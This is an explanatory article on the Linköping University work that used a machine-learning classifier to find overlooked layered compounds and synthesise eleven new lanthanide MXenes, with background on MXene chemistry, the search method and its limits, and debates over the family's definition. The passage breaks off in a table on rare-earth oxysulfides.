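# The eleven new MXenes made at Linköping University after an AI search of materials databases

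## What was announced, and what is an MXene?

On 29 October 2026 the journal *Science* published online a paper about MXenes (pronounced "max-eens"), a family of materials whose sheets are only a few atoms thick. Its fourteen authors, most of them at Linköping University in Sweden, used machine learning to search databases of crystal structures. They found layered compounds that other chemists had made, often decades earlier, and that share the structure of MXenes, though the field had not recognised them as MXenes. Guided by these compounds, the team made eleven MXenes that it reports as new: Pr2CF2, Pr2CBr2, Nd2CF2, Nd2CBr2, Sm2CF2, Sm2CBr2, Tb2CF2, Tb2CBr2, Ho2CBr2, Tm2CF2 and Tm2CBr2. The team's combinations of seven metals with fluorine or bromine also include three that were already on record.

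The first author is Ali Saffar Shamshirgar, and the work comes from the group of Johanna Rosén, professor of materials physics, with colleagues in Estonia and Finland, according to Linköping University's *Hidden and forgotten 2D materials are discovered with AI* (2026). Both that announcement and an August preprint, *Data-driven discovery and rapid, direct synthesis of MXenes* (Saffar Shamshirgar, Portugal and colleagues, 2026), report eleven new compounds, but the announcement gives the number of old compounds as 33 and the preprint gives it as 38. The preprint has twelve of the fourteen authors and lists only Swedish and Estonian addresses, so the two authors added later, Topias Jussila and Maarit Karppinen, presumably account for Finland.

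### One sheet, and a stack of them

All eleven formulas follow the pattern M2CT2, where M is a metal, C is carbon, and T is the termination, meaning the atoms that cover the two faces of the sheet. The general formula for MXenes is M(n+1)X(n)T(x), where X is a site that can hold carbon or nitrogen and n runs from 1 to 4. M2CT2 has n = 1, so it is the thinnest kind.

One sheet consists of five flat layers of atoms, each a triangular grid, stacked in the order T-M-C-M-T. In Tm2CF2 the order is fluorine, thulium, carbon, thulium, fluorine. Each carbon atom sits between the two metal layers, with three metal atoms below it and three above. Strong bonds hold all five layers together. The sheet's two fluorine layers are a little under half a nanometre apart, based on the dimensions that Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues measured.

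A gap separates this sheet from the next, which begins with its own fluorine layer. The fluorine layers on either side of the gap have no chemical bond between them, and only weak van der Waals forces hold the sheets together. The whole solid therefore repeats the pattern T-M-C-M-T, gap. One sheet plus one gap is 0.625 nanometres thick in Tm2CF2, so a stack one millimetre high contains about 1.6 million sheets.

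Chemists call such a stack a multilayer MXene. Delamination separates it into single sheets or packets of a few, and only the separated sheets are two-dimensional in the strict sense. The eleven new compounds are multilayer solids. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues define a multilayer MXene as a layered compound of M2X slabs, with a third element on their surfaces, that would yield M2XT2 sheets if delaminated. The definition therefore includes compounds that have not yet been delaminated.

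### The acid route

The first MXene came out of battery research. In 2011 a group at Drexel University in Philadelphia was trying to get lithium ions into a class of layered solids called MAX phases (Anasori and Naguib, 2023, *Two-dimensional MXenes*). A MAX phase contains the same M and X slabs as an MXene, but it has a single layer of another element, A, often aluminium, between the slabs, where an MXene has terminations and gaps. In Argonne National Laboratory's *From atomic chaos to custom materials*, the researcher Brian Wyatt compares a MAX phase to a textbook with its pages glued shut. The Drexel group found that hydrofluoric acid, a solution of hydrogen fluoride (HF) in water, dissolves the A layers, which are the glue in this comparison, and leaves the slabs. *Two‐Dimensional Nanocrystals Produced by Exfoliation of Ti3AlC2* (Naguib, Kurtoglu and colleagues, 2011) reported sheets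 of titanium carbide, stacks of these sheets, and some sheets that had rolled up into cones.

In a follow-up paper, Naguib (2012) and co-workers introduced the name "MXene" to reflect the loss of the A from MAX and the materials' similarity to graphene, the one-atom-thick form of carbon.

For the titanium compound the procedure goes as follows. The chemist heats a mixture of elemental powders, typically to between 1350 and 1600 °C, until it reacts to form the MAX phase Ti3AlC2, and then stirs the powdered product into the acid. The first attempt used 50% hydrofluoric acid at room temperature for two hours; the 2012 work on other MAX phases needed between 10 and 72 hours. The acid works its way in from the edges of each grain and attacks the aluminium, which is more reactive than the carbide slabs and which only comparatively weak metallic bonds hold in place. In its simplest form the reaction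 is

Ti3AlC2 + 3 HF → Ti3C2 + AlF3 + 1.5 H2

The bare titanium surfaces do not stay bare. They react at once with whatever the liquid offers, for example

Ti3C2 + 2 HF → Ti3C2F2 + H2

Water competes with the fluoride, so the actual product carries a mixture of fluorine, oxygen and hydroxyl groups in proportions that chemists can't fully control. The usual formula therefore ends in Tx, with x unspecified, whereas the new compounds have F2 or Br2. Washing then removes the acid and the aluminium fluoride, leaving a multilayer powder. To delaminate it, chemists insert molecules such as dimethyl sulfoxide, or ions surrounded by water, between the sheets to push them apart, often with the help of ultrasound.

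Etching with hydrofluoric acid has several drawbacks. The acid passes through skin and poisons the tissue underneath, so even a small burn from the concentrated acid can be dangerous. The reaction gives off hydrogen, which is flammable, and washing produces waste water containing acid and fluoride, which must be treated. According to Karabchevsky, Watad and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Optical Properties of MXenes for Photonic Applications*, chromium and molybdenum tend to bond more strongly to the A layer than titanium does, so they need harsher etching, which can also remove atoms from the sheets.

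Since 2014, many laboratories have used a milder recipe that mixes lithium fluoride with hydrochloric acid, so they don't have to handle stock hydrofluoric acid (HF). Others etch with an electric current in a solution containing very little HF, or with molten metal chlorides above 500 °C, a method that also gives sheets with one uniform termination. A few groups make MXenes without a MAX phase. Karabchevsky and colleagues, for example, describe making Ti2CCl2 directly from titanium, graphite and titanium tetrachloride at 950 °C in a sealed quartz tube. The Linköping route is also direct, but its heat comes from the reaction itself. Etching in fluoride solutions is still the most common way to make an MXene.

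### How many there are

The usual count of MXenes is about fifty, and it has hardly changed in years. Anasori and Naguib gave that figure in 2023. Drexel University's *Understanding Orderly and Disorderly Behavior in 2D Nanomaterials Could Enable Bespoke Design* gives "more than 50", while Biby and Musgrave (2026), in *High-Fidelity In Silico Dataset of Ordered Binary and Ternary MXenes*, give fewer than 50. The field has kept advancing, and the count has stayed flat largely because of what people agree to include. Downes, Shuck and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Three Isoelemental MXenes and Their Structure−Property Relationships*, explicitly exclude solid solutions, in which several metals share the same sites in varying proportions, and differences in termination from their count of "nearly 50".

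The number of new MXenes in the October announcement depends on the counting convention. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues write that their work adds 49 members to the family, 38 by recognition and 11 by synthesis, which would roughly double it. But they count each termination separately. If one counts only the metal carbide core, as Downes and colleagues do, the eleven new formulas reduce to six (Pr2C, Nd2C, Sm2C, Tb2C, Ho2C and Tm2C), and the holmium one was already on record with fluorine on its surfaces. Counting terminations separately is defensible, because they change the properties a good deal, but the older total of fifty was counted differently, so the 49 can't be added to it.

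### Why nearly all of them are metals

Ti3C2Tx, the MXene from 2011 and still the standard one, conducts electricity at up to 24,000 siemens per centimetre, about a twenty-fifth of the figure for copper. That is very good for a material that can be sprayed on from a water-based ink, which is why MXenes are of interest for battery electrodes and for coatings that block radio interference. But because Ti3C2Tx is metallic, it cannot be switched off, which rules out uses such as the channel of a transistor. A transistor channel needs a semiconductor, in which electrons can move freely only after they gain a certain amount of energy, called the band gap. Silicon's band gap is 1.12 electronvolts (eV).

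Biby and Musgrave calculated the electronic structure of 1,040 MXene sheets without terminations, using density functional theory, the standard quantum-mechanical method for computing the energy and properties of a solid. Almost all had little or no band gap. Twenty-seven had gaps between 0.1 and 0.17 eV, and one, a scandium carbide with a regular pattern of missing metal atoms, reached 0.47 eV. According to Biby and Musgrave, the surface metal atoms have spare electrons, which spread through the metal layers and form broad bands with no gap just above the filled levels.

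Terminations take up some of those electrons, and a rough count shows when none are left to conduct. In Ti2CCl2, the two titanium atoms supply four outer electrons each, or eight in all. Carbon takes four and the two chlorine atoms take one each, which leaves two to conduct. If titanium is replaced with a metal that gives three electrons, the two metal atoms supply only six. Carbon and chlorine take all six, so none remain to carry a current.

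Real bonds are less ionic than this electron count implies, but detailed calculations support the same conclusion. *Semiconductive and Ferromagnetic Lanthanide MXenes Derived from Carbon Intercalated Two-dimensional Halides* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from a group in Ningbo, China, that made related compounds by another method, compares such metals with titanium and niobium. Chlorine doesn't use up all the electrons in the d orbitals of titanium or niobium, so the sheet stays metallic. The three-electron metals have few d electrons to begin with, and chlorine empties those states completely.

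MXenes also mostly lack magnetism. Theorists have predicted it many times, but Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues note that it remains largely absent from experiments on MXenes with a single transition metal. A sheet that was both magnetic and semiconducting would interest people who work on spintronics, which aims to store and process information using the magnetic orientation, or spin, of electrons as well as their charge. The applications proposed in the preprint are magnetic memories and filters that let through electrons of only one spin direction.

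### The rare-earth metals

The metals that give three electrons are the rare earths: scandium, yttrium and the fifteen lanthanides, from lanthanum to lutetium. Nearly all of them usually have a charge of 3+ in compounds. The most notable exception in the Linköping calculations is europium, which often has a charge of 2+, but none of the eleven compounds contains it.

Because the rare earths have similar outer electrons, their chemistry is similar, and a structure that forms with one will probably form with its neighbours in the series. Along the series, the inner 4f orbitals fill from zero electrons in the lanthanum ion to fourteen in the lutetium ion. In the ions between them, some of these electrons are unpaired, and each unpaired electron acts as a small magnet. Gadolinium has seven, the most possible. According to Fang and colleagues, the 4f electrons stay close to their own atoms and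 have energies far from those that determine whether the solid conducts. The 4f electrons can therefore make the sheet magnetic while the near-absence of another set of electrons makes it a semiconductor.

Acid etching is a poor way to make lanthanide MXenes. Chemists lacked simple MAX phases in which a lanthanide fills every M site. They made mixed ones, with two molybdenum atoms for each lanthanide atom, but etching removed the lanthanide along with the aluminium and left sheets of molybdenum carbide full of holes. In 2023, Anasori and Naguib wrote that nobody had yet etched a lanthanide MAX phase into an MXene that kept its lanthanide.

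Yet layered solids with the formula M2CT2 and a rare earth on the M site had existed since the 1980s. Solid-state chemists made them by heating the ingredients together, without a MAX phase or acid, and called them carbide halides, chloride carbides or carbide bromides. A paper in a German journal reported a gadolinium carbide bromide in 1985. The following year, John Corbett's group at Iowa State University described "double-metal-layered" chlorides of scandium, yttrium and zirconium, with the formula written as M2Cl2C. Rosén's remark in the Linköping University announcement that researchers "sometimes reinvent the wheel" applies here, since a literature search for M2CCl2 or "MXene" would have missed the 1986 paper.

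Such a solid is an MXene if the name describes a structure, any stack of T-M-C-M-T sheets, but not if it means a material made by removing the A layer from a MAX phase. The field had largely adopted the structural definition before the Linköping search began, since MXenes grown directly from simple ingredients don't come from a MAX phase either. Researchers had also started to go back to old papers. A forgotten 1986 paper by Corbett, apparently the one on the layered chlorides, inspired a cheaper method of growing MXenes from vapour, according to the University of Chicago's *Research reinvents MXene synthesis*. Chemists had already grown one of the compounds in the 1986 paper, the zirconium chloride carbide Zr2CCl2, from vapour in 2023 and reported it as an MXene.

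## How did the AI search of the databases work?

Corbett's 1986 paper came back into use because someone happened to look at it again. The Linköping team instead searched for such compounds systematically, using databases that store crystal structures in a form software can compare. A classifier narrowed the initial 541 candidates to 270. Keeping only the compounds that someone had already made left 33, and a manual search of the literature added 17, for a total of 50.

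The "AI" in the university's headline is the classifier, which scores how closely a crystal structure already on file resembles an MXene. It doesn't invent compounds or plan how to make them. An ordinary laptop can sort a few hundred structures this way in seconds, although a photo caption in Linköping University's announcement mentions AI and supercomputers together. The heavy computing will have been the later quantum-mechanical calculations on 45 compounds.

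### The filter before the learning

The team used the Materials Project, run from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, and the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD), from Northwestern University near Chicago. Both databases hold crystal structures together with properties calculated by density functional theory. Both are large. *Massive Discovery of Low-Dimensional Materials from Universal Computational Strategy* (Bagheri, Berger and colleagues, 2026) started from 153,234 materials in the Materials Project alone. Some entries are based on crystals that chemists made and measured, while others exist only as calculations, often because a theorist swapped one element for another in a known structure.

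The first filter used only the chemical formula. It kept compounds of three elements in the ratio 2:1:2, with each element drawn from a set list for its role as metal, X or termination. This reduced well over a hundred thousand entries to 541, a far bigger cut than the classifier made afterwards.

Before any learning took place, the team restricted the search to compounds with elements in the ratio 2:1:2. This is the ratio in M2XT2, the thinnest kind of MXene, so the search could not return anything thicker. It would have excluded Ti3C2F2, an idealised form of the standard MXene, as well as any compound with two metals or with a mixture of fluorine and oxygen on its faces. The new compounds all have the formula M2CT2 partly because of this restriction.

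The filter also let through a family of rare-earth oxysulfides, which chemists normally write as M2O2S and the team writes as M2SO2. With a rare-earth metal, the charges balance whether X is carbon and T is fluorine or X is sulfur (2−) and T is oxygen (2−), and the lists allowed both combinations.

### From a crystal to a score

Holmium carbide fluoride (Ho2CF2), which chemists described in 1992, shows how the rest of the search worked. It has three elements in the right ratio, so it passed the first filter. Its crystal-structure file lists the size and shape of the unit cell (the smallest block that repeats through the crystal), the symmetry, and the positions of the atoms. *Materials Data on Ho2CF2* (Materials Project, 2020) assigns the compound to the space group P-3m1, one of the 230 possible symmetries of a crystal. Given this symmetry, four numbers describe the whole five-atom cell: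 its width, its height, and the heights of the holmium and fluorine atoms within it.

A classifier needs the same set of numbers for every crystal, however many atoms the cell holds, so software converts each file into structural descriptors. These typically include the distances between neighbouring atoms, the number of neighbours each atom has, and the volume per atom. In Ho2CF2, for instance, each carbon atom has six holmium neighbours, all 0.250 nanometres away.

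The team compared four models and used a random forest, a standard method dating from 2001 that combines many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a material's descriptors, such as whether a certain distance is below a certain value, and then classifies the material as "MXene" or "other". The computer builds the tests from examples. At each branch, it tries a random selection of descriptors and keeps the test that best separates the MXenes from the rest. It continues splitting the examples until each group is all or nearly all one class. Each tree uses a different random sample of the examples, so the trees make different mistakes, and their average is more reliable than any one tree.

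The score is the share of trees that classify a material as an MXene. Ho2CF2 scored 0.848. The ten scores discussed here are all multiples of 0.002, as they would be if the forest had 500 trees and each gave a yes or no. If so, 424 of the 500 trees classified Ho2CF2 as an MXene.

Such a score is best used for ranking. Though often called a probability, a score of 0.848 doesn't mean that the compound has an 85% chance of being an MXene, because the team trained the forest on equal numbers of MXenes and other structures, and the proportion among the 541 candidates may have been different. The team set the cutoff at 0.8 instead of the 0.5 of a simple majority, which excludes more false positives but also misses more real MXenes. Ho2CF2 scored above the cutoff, and it also passed the next check, for an experimental tag, because its entry is based on a real sample.

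### What the forest learned from

The training set had 525 MXene structures and 525 others. Chemists have made only about fifty MXenes by the usual count, and counting each termination separately would still leave the total far below 525. Most of the MXenes in the training set must therefore be calculated structures that nobody has made. This is reasonable for training a program to recognize MXenes, but the forest then learns MXenes as theorists have modeled them, including any emphasis on particular metals and terminations.

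If the 525 negatives in the training set are ordinary crystals of all sorts, the forest can easily tell them from MXenes, and high accuracy on examples held back from training would show only that it can do this easy task. The candidates all had the formula of an MXene already, so the forest had the harder task of separating real MXenes from compounds that only share the formula. A fair test would use 2:1:2 compounds that a chemist had sorted by hand.

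Overlap between the training set and the candidates would also raise the scores of the shared compounds, making the 0.8 cutoff less strict for them than for new compounds. In the standard procedure, the computer draws each tree's sample from the 1,050 examples with replacement, so about 63% of the trees are trained on any given example. A fully grown tree nearly always classifies those examples correctly. A compound that was in the training set as an MXene would therefore score about 0.63 from those trees alone, and it would pass 0.8 if only 46% of the remaining trees also classified it as an MXene.

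A simple remedy is to average a compound's score only over the trees that did not use that compound in training. Frey, Wang and colleagues (2019) did this for a related problem in *Prediction of Synthesis of 2D Metal Carbides and Nitrides (MXenes)*. With just ten known MXenes containing a single metal, they also tested the method by leaving out one at a time, training on the other nine, and checking whether the model identified the missing one.

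### Testing the scores against the structures

The scores can also be compared with the Materials Project's descriptions of the same crystals. Software generates these descriptions by determining which atoms are bonded, mainly from the distances between them, and then whether the bonds extend in two directions or three.

The software describes Ho2CF2 as three-dimensional because it counts a contact between neighbouring sheets as a bond. Each holmium atom has three fluorine neighbours in its own sheet, 0.238 nanometres away, and a fourth in the next sheet, directly above or below it, 0.262 nanometres away. In the scandium compound Sc2CCl2, the larger chlorine atoms hold the sheets further apart, so no bond crosses the gap and the software describes the compound as two-dimensional.

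| Materials Project record | Description | Bond across the gap, compared with those in the sheet | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ce2SO2 | three-dimensional | about equal | 0.988 |
| Sc2NCl2 | two-dimensional | none | 0.984 |
| Sm2SO2 | three-dimensional | 1% longer | 0.972 |
| Er2SO2 | three-dimensional | 1% longer | 0.968 |
| Nd2SO2 | three-dimensional | about equal | 0.956 |
| Lu2CCl2 | two-dimensional | none | 0.952 |
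| La2SO2 | three-dimensional | about equal | 0.948 |
| Eu2SO2 | three-dimensional | 2% longer | 0.914 |
| Ho2CF2 | three-dimensional | 10% longer | 0.848 |
| Sc2CCl2 | two-dimensional | none | 0.802 |

The scores do not reflect how separate the sheets are. The six oxysulfides average 0.96 and the three carbides 0.87, although in the oxysulfides the bonds across the supposed gap are practically as short as those within the sheet. In the lanthanum compound, the metal–oxygen bond across the gap is 0.242 nanometres long, while the lanthanum–sulfur bonds within the sheet are 0.305 nanometres. The forest's scores evidently depended on the arrangement of the atoms, which is the same in both families, and little on which bonds are strong. The negative training examples may have included too few crystals like these for the forest to learn the difference.

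Sc2CCl2, by contrast, barely passed, with a score of 0.802, although it is one of the chlorides in Corbett's paper and as clear an example of the T-M-C-M-T sheet as the databases offer. That score is 401 votes from 500 trees, and one fewer would have left it at exactly 0.8, when it needed to be above 0.8. Its nitrogen counterpart Sc2NCl2, with the same metal, termination and symmetry, scored 0.984. Ten compounds are a small sample, and all of them passed, so they give no idea of how many genuine MXenes the search missed, but a compound like Sc2CCl2 should not have come so close to failing.

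A fixed rule, without any machine learning, might have worked nearly as well. In *Data-driven quest for two-dimensional non-van der Waals materials*, Friedrich, Ghorbani-Asl and colleagues (2021) searched about 60,000 compounds for crystals built like the iron ores hematite and ilmenite. They counted two crystals as the same type if they had the same space group, the same Pearson symbol (a code for the lattice and the number of atoms in the cell) and atoms in the same kinds of positions. With Sc2CCl2 as the template, this rule would find nine of the ten compounds in the table. It would miss Lu2CCl2, which has a different space group, R-3m, because its stacking repeats after three sheets instead of one. A second template would catch it. The forest's advantage is that nobody has to list the stackings beforehand, but neither method would reject the oxysulfides.

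### From 270 to 50

Of the 270 compounds above the cutoff, the team kept the 33 that had an experimental tag, because it was looking for compounds that already existed. The other 237 are candidates for someone to make. The final total of 50 includes all 33 tagged compounds and 17 found by hand.

The classifier was less important than the order of the steps suggests. If tagged entries were as common among the 271 rejected compounds as among the 270 accepted ones, about 66 of the original 541 had the tag. A crystallographer could look through 66 structures in a day or two, so the classifier saved some work for this family but was hardly necessary. It would matter more in a search with a looser formula filter and tens of thousands of candidates, and the team suggests extending the approach to other families of materials.

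The manual search added 17 of the 50 compounds on the final list, and the preprint names all but one of them. The automatic steps could have missed a compound because neither database contained it, its entry lacked the tag, or the classifier scored it too low. Only the last would be the classifier's error. The preprint counts 38 of the 50 compounds as previously unrecognised and calls these the Treasure Chest.

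### Other ways to search

Frey and colleagues worked on the reverse problem, starting with MXenes that theorists had proposed and asking which of them chemists could make. Eleven transition metals, carbon or nitrogen, and three thicknesses gave 66 possible MXenes, and combining these with twelve A elements gave 792 possible MAX phases. Their model used more than 80 descriptors, including the energy of formation and the charge on each atom. It had no negative examples, because a compound that nobody has made may still be makeable. In each round, the program labelled a random subset of the unmade compounds as negative and built a decision tree, and it then averaged the results over many rounds. It identified 18 promising MXenes and 111 promising MAX phases. The search did not cover lanthanides or any route that avoids a MAX phase.

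Lu, Fan and colleagues, in *A fast composition-stability machine learning model for screening MAX phases*, used the same algorithm, a random forest, to predict which MAX phases are stable, and it guided them to a new one, Ti2SnN. Generative models can propose candidates of their own. *Conditional Generative Models Enable Targeted Exploration of MAX Phase Design Space* (2026) applies this approach to MAX phases. The Linköping classifier does not predict stability or propose new candidates.

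Most searches for two-dimensional materials don't look for a particular family. In *Two-dimensional materials from high-throughput computational exfoliation of experimentally known compounds* (2016), Mounet, Gibertini and colleagues used geometry to pick out layered crystals from two databases of experimental structures, then calculated how strongly the layers hold together. *Beyond geometrical screening in predicting two-dimensional materials* (2026) points out that geometry wrongly excludes crystals that don't look layered but would still separate into sheets. Such a search could miss a compound like Ho2CF2, which has one long bond across the gap between its layers. The Linköping classifier did better here because it selected compounds by family resemblance.

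Newer searches consider the strength of the bonds. Bagheri and colleagues calculated how stiffly each pair of atoms is connected, meaning how much force acts on one atom when the other moves slightly. They then counted only the stiff connections to see whether the crystal stayed in one piece or separated into clusters, chains or sheets. Density functional theory is too slow to do this on a large scale, so they used a machine-learning model that approximates it. The two methods agreed about the dimensionality of 90% of 4,458 test crystals. Among 35,689 structures that geometric methods had not classed as low-dimensional, the researchers used the model to find 9,139 that were, including 3,057 made of sheets. A group in Dresden took a similar approach to more than 24,000 non-layered crystals and selected 2,531 candidates, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Search of 24,000 Crystals Reveals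 Thousands of New Possibilities* (2026). One of the group's methods, described in *High-Throughput Prediction of Exfoliable Non-van der Waals Materials from a Universal Potential* (2025), cuts the weakest bonds in a crystal until separate sheets remain.

This kind of calculation could test the oxysulfides directly. Bagheri and colleagues describe Eu2O2CN2, a crystal made of europium oxide layers with small carbon–nitrogen units between them. If Eu2SO2 is similar, its strongly bonded sheets would be made of europium and oxygen, with sulfur between the sheets. The gap between two oxygen layers in the MXene description would then run through the middle of one of these sheets.

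## Which overlooked compounds did the search find, and are they MXenes?

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues sort their 50 compounds into three groups. Eight were described as MXenes when first reported, all since 2019: Ti2CCl2, Ti2CBr2, Ti2CTe2, Ti2NCl2, Nb2CCl2, Nb2CSe2, Mo2CCl2 and Y2CF2. Four are older compounds that other researchers had already connected with MXenes: Nb2CS2, Ta2CS2, Ta2CSe2 and Zr2CCl2. The remaining 38 make up the Treasure Chest. Chemists made 36 of these before the first MXene appeared in 2011, and the other two, both hafnium compounds, date from 2013 and 2016.

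Linköping University's announcement counts 33 old compounds, while the preprint lists 38, and the university does not explain the difference. In the preprint, 33 candidates have an experimental tag in the databases, and subtracting the five compounds that the team remade from the 38 also leaves 33. Either match could be a coincidence, and the list may have changed between the August preprint and the October paper. The preprint names all 38 compounds and gives a year and a source for each.

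### What is in the Treasure Chest

| Kind of compound | Number | Members | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxysulfides | 16 | M2SO2, where M is scandium, yttrium or any lanthanide except promethium | 1949–1978 |
| Carbide halides | 9 | Gd2CF2, Gd2CCl2, Gd2CBr2, Ho2CF2, Lu2CCl2, Sc2CCl2, Y2CCl2, Y2CBr2, Zr2CBr2 | 1985–1995 |
| Nitride halides | 2 | Sc2NCl2, Zr2NCl2 | 1986 |
| Phosphide halides | 3 | La2PBr2, La2PI2, Y2PBr2 | 2007 |
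| Phosphide tellurides | 2 | Zr2PTe2, Hf2PTe2 | 2009, 2016 |
| Nitride sulfides of zirconium and hafnium | 2 | Zr2SN2, Hf2SN2 | 2003, 2013 |
| Thorium and uranium compounds | 4 | Th2ON2, Th2SN2, U2SN2, U2PN2 | 1966–1969 |

Only the eleven carbide and nitride halides have carbon or nitrogen in the middle of the sheet. The other 27 compounds have sulfur (20), phosphorus (six) or oxygen (one) there.

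A few chemists account for most of the list. Twelve of the 16 oxysulfides come from a 1958 paper by H. A. Eick. All eleven carbide and nitride halides come from John Corbett's group in Iowa or from two groups in Germany, Arndt Simon and co-workers and Thomas Schleid and Gerd Meyer. The two oldest entries, the oxysulfides of cerium and lanthanum, come from a 1949 paper by W. H. Zachariasen, which also covers plutonium oxysulfide. The search allowed plutonium as a metal, yet the plutonium compound is missing from the 38, so the list is probably incomplete. La2PBr2 and La2PI2 have scores of 0.800, although the stated cutoff admits only scores above 0.8, so either the scores were rounded down or the team included ties.

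### The chlorides of 1986

Corbett's group was studying metal halides with too few halogen atoms to take up all the metal's outer electrons, not looking for sheets of carbide. The leftover electrons bind the metal atoms to one another, often in clusters of six at the corners of an octahedron. Another atom at the center makes such a cluster more stable. In *Coordination chemistry in the solid state*, Corbett (1992) counted about 24 elements that can fill this position in clusters of metals like scandium and zirconium.

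For a doctoral thesis at Iowa State, *Synthesis and characterization of new reduced scandium chlorides stabilized by interstitial atoms*, Hwu (1985) made a series of scandium chlorides with increasingly connected octahedra. Sc7Cl12N contains separate clusters. In Sc5Cl8C the octahedra form single chains, and in Sc7Cl10C2 they form double chains. In Sc2Cl2C, written Sc2CCl2 in the MXene papers, they form a continuous sheet.

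Hwu was also the first author of the group's 1986 paper on the layered chlorides. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues trace six of their 50 compounds to that paper: Sc2CCl2, Y2CCl2, Zr2CCl2, Zr2CBr2, Sc2NCl2 and Zr2NCl2. A companion study from Iowa State, *Photoelectron and extended-Hueckel study of the double-metal-layered zirconium monochloride*, examined the bonding. Zirconium monochloride is a solid made of Cl-Zr-Zr-Cl slabs, and the study treats the carbides as if they were formed by shifting its atomic layers into a slightly different order and inserting carbon between the two metal layers. Measured electron energies and a band calculation both showed that the zirconium compound is a metal. The electron count for Ti2CCl2 also indicates a metal, because titanium has as many outer electrons as zirconium.

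Chemists had also put other atoms between the sheets. *Interstitial and intercalation chemistry of the double-metal-layered yttrium monochloride* reports heating yttrium, yttrium trichloride, an alkali metal chloride and carbon in sealed tantalum tubes at 950 °C for one to three weeks. This produced black plates of yttrium chloride carbide containing some alkali metal, with yields above 90%. Storing alkali metal ions between sheets later became one of the main uses proposed for MXenes.

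By the mid-1980s, chemists had determined crystal structures, measured electron spectra, calculated band structures and run intercalation experiments on compounds that a materials scientist today might call MXenes. They saw the host as a layered chloride, stabilised by carbon as a guest, whereas MXene researchers treat a carbide as the host and chlorine as its surface covering.

In 2019 a group in North Carolina adapted the 1986 paper's chemistry to make the fluoride Y2CF2. Dmitri Talapin's group in Chicago then extended the method from zirconium to titanium, the metal in the most common MXenes, according to the University of Chicago's *Research unveils new way to make futuristic 2D materials*. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), from the same group, also used zirconium in *Direct synthesis and chemical vapor deposition of 2D carbide and nitride MXenes*. They exposed zirconium foil at 975 °C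 to methane and the vapour of zirconium tetrachloride or tetrabromide, and sheets of Zr2CCl2 or Zr2CBr2 grew upright on the foil.

Wang and colleagues called both products MXenes. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues cite this paper as their reason for listing the chloride as already rediscovered, but they leave the bromide in the Treasure Chest, among the compounds nobody had recognised. Fang and colleagues also made five more of the 38 compounds in the Treasure Chest (Sc2CCl2, Y2CCl2, Gd2CCl2, Gd2CBr2 and Lu2CCl2) and called them MXenes in an October 2024 preprint. The Linköping preprint cites that work, but only for an erbium compound. Moving these five and the bromide to the rediscovered group would leave 32 compounds in the Treasure Chest.

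### The niobium carbosulfide

Nb2CS2 is a stack of S-Nb-C-Nb-S sheets. In 1992 H. Boller and K. Hiebl described a family of compounds with another metal, such as vanadium, iron or copper, between these sheets. They also obtained Nb2CS2 without the extra metal, apparently by removing it and leaving the sheets intact. Chemists call such a reaction topochemical, because the framework survives while the composition changes. Etching a MAX phase works on a similar principle. The Nb2CS2 they obtained was metastable, meaning that it persists although another arrangement of the same atoms has lower energy.

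Vladislav Kamysbayev, Talapin and colleagues in Chicago made the same composition by a different route in 2020. They started with carbide MXenes whose faces carried halogen atoms and replaced those atoms with others, including sulfur. Wang and colleagues describe the reaction as nucleophilic substitution, in which an incoming negative ion bonds to the metal and displaces the halide. The 1992 chemists had instead removed a metal from a compound that already contained sulfur. Four of the eight compounds listed as MXenes from the start, Nb2CCl2, Nb2CSe2, Ti2CBr2 and Ti2CTe2, come from the same 2020 paper.

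Researchers have not settled on "MXene" as the name for these sulfides. In 2022 Michael Naguib, who had introduced the word a decade earlier, and co-workers published a paper on the niobium and tantalum carbosulfides. Its title calls them transition metal carbo-chalcogenides, "a new family of 2D materials". Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues, however, cite it as bringing Ta2CS2 into the MXene family. In 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced similar layered compounds under another name, transition metal chalcogenide carbides and nitrides, or TMXC.

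### Two definitions

MXene researchers usually define the family by both chemistry and structure. *The world of two-dimensional carbides and nitrides (MXenes)*, a 2021 review by VahidMohammadi, Rosén and Gogotsi, covers sheets in which carbon or nitrogen sits between layers of metal. Wang and colleagues specify an early transition metal, such as titanium, vanadium, niobium or molybdenum. *A Panoramic View of MXenes via an Atomic Coordination-Based Design Strategy* (2026) still uses the short form, two-dimensional transition metal carbides and nitrides.

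Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues widen this definition. The metal may also be a lanthanide or an actinide (the row of heavy elements that includes thorium and uranium), and the middle of the sheet may hold carbon, nitrogen "or related light elements". They still require that delamination would yield M2XT2 sheets. The number of Treasure Chest compounds that qualify depends heavily on which of these requirements one keeps.

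| Requirement | Compounds that meet it, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Scandium, yttrium or zirconium as the metal, with carbon or nitrogen in the middle | 6 |
| Carbon or nitrogen in the middle, with lanthanides allowed | 11 |
| Chlorine, bromine, iodine or tellurium on the faces, whatever is in the middle | 14 |
| The team's definition, as the team applies it | 38 |

Extending the definition of MXenes to include lanthanides is easy to defend. Gadolinium is a lanthanide, but its 3+ ion is nearly the same size as that of yttrium, which counts as a transition metal. In *Synthesis and Electronic Structure of a Crystalline Stack of MXene Sheets*, the North Carolina paper on Y2CF2, Druffel, Lanetti and colleagues (2019) note that Gd2CF2 and Ho2CF2 have the same structure as Y2CF2, with very similar dimensions. A definition that included only the yttrium compound would separate nearly identical crystals.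 The eleven new Linköping compounds are all lanthanide carbides, so counting them as MXenes requires this extension but not the one that allows sulfur, phosphorus or oxygen in the middle.

### The oxysulfides

The sixteen oxysulfides are the hardest to accept as MXenes. They are also well known. Yttrium oxysulfide with a little europium produced the red in colour television tubes, and gadolinium oxysulfide turns X-rays into visible light in medical detectors. In the same month as the Linköping preprint, Ferrenti, Khoroshun and colleagues (2026) reported making new samples of the lanthanide series and measuring the magnetism of its twelve magnetic members in *Rare-earth oxysulfides RE2O2S as model mixed-anion frustrated magnets*.

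Ferrenti and colleagues describe the crystal as a stack of slabs, each with two metal layers that oxygen joins together, and with sulfur joining one slab to the next. The supposed gap between MXene sheets therefore runs through the middle of each slab, between the two metal layers that oxygen joins. The distances between metal atoms show the difference from a carbide:

| Compound | Nearest metal atoms on either side of the sheet's middle | Nearest metal atoms across the supposed gap |
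|---|---|---|
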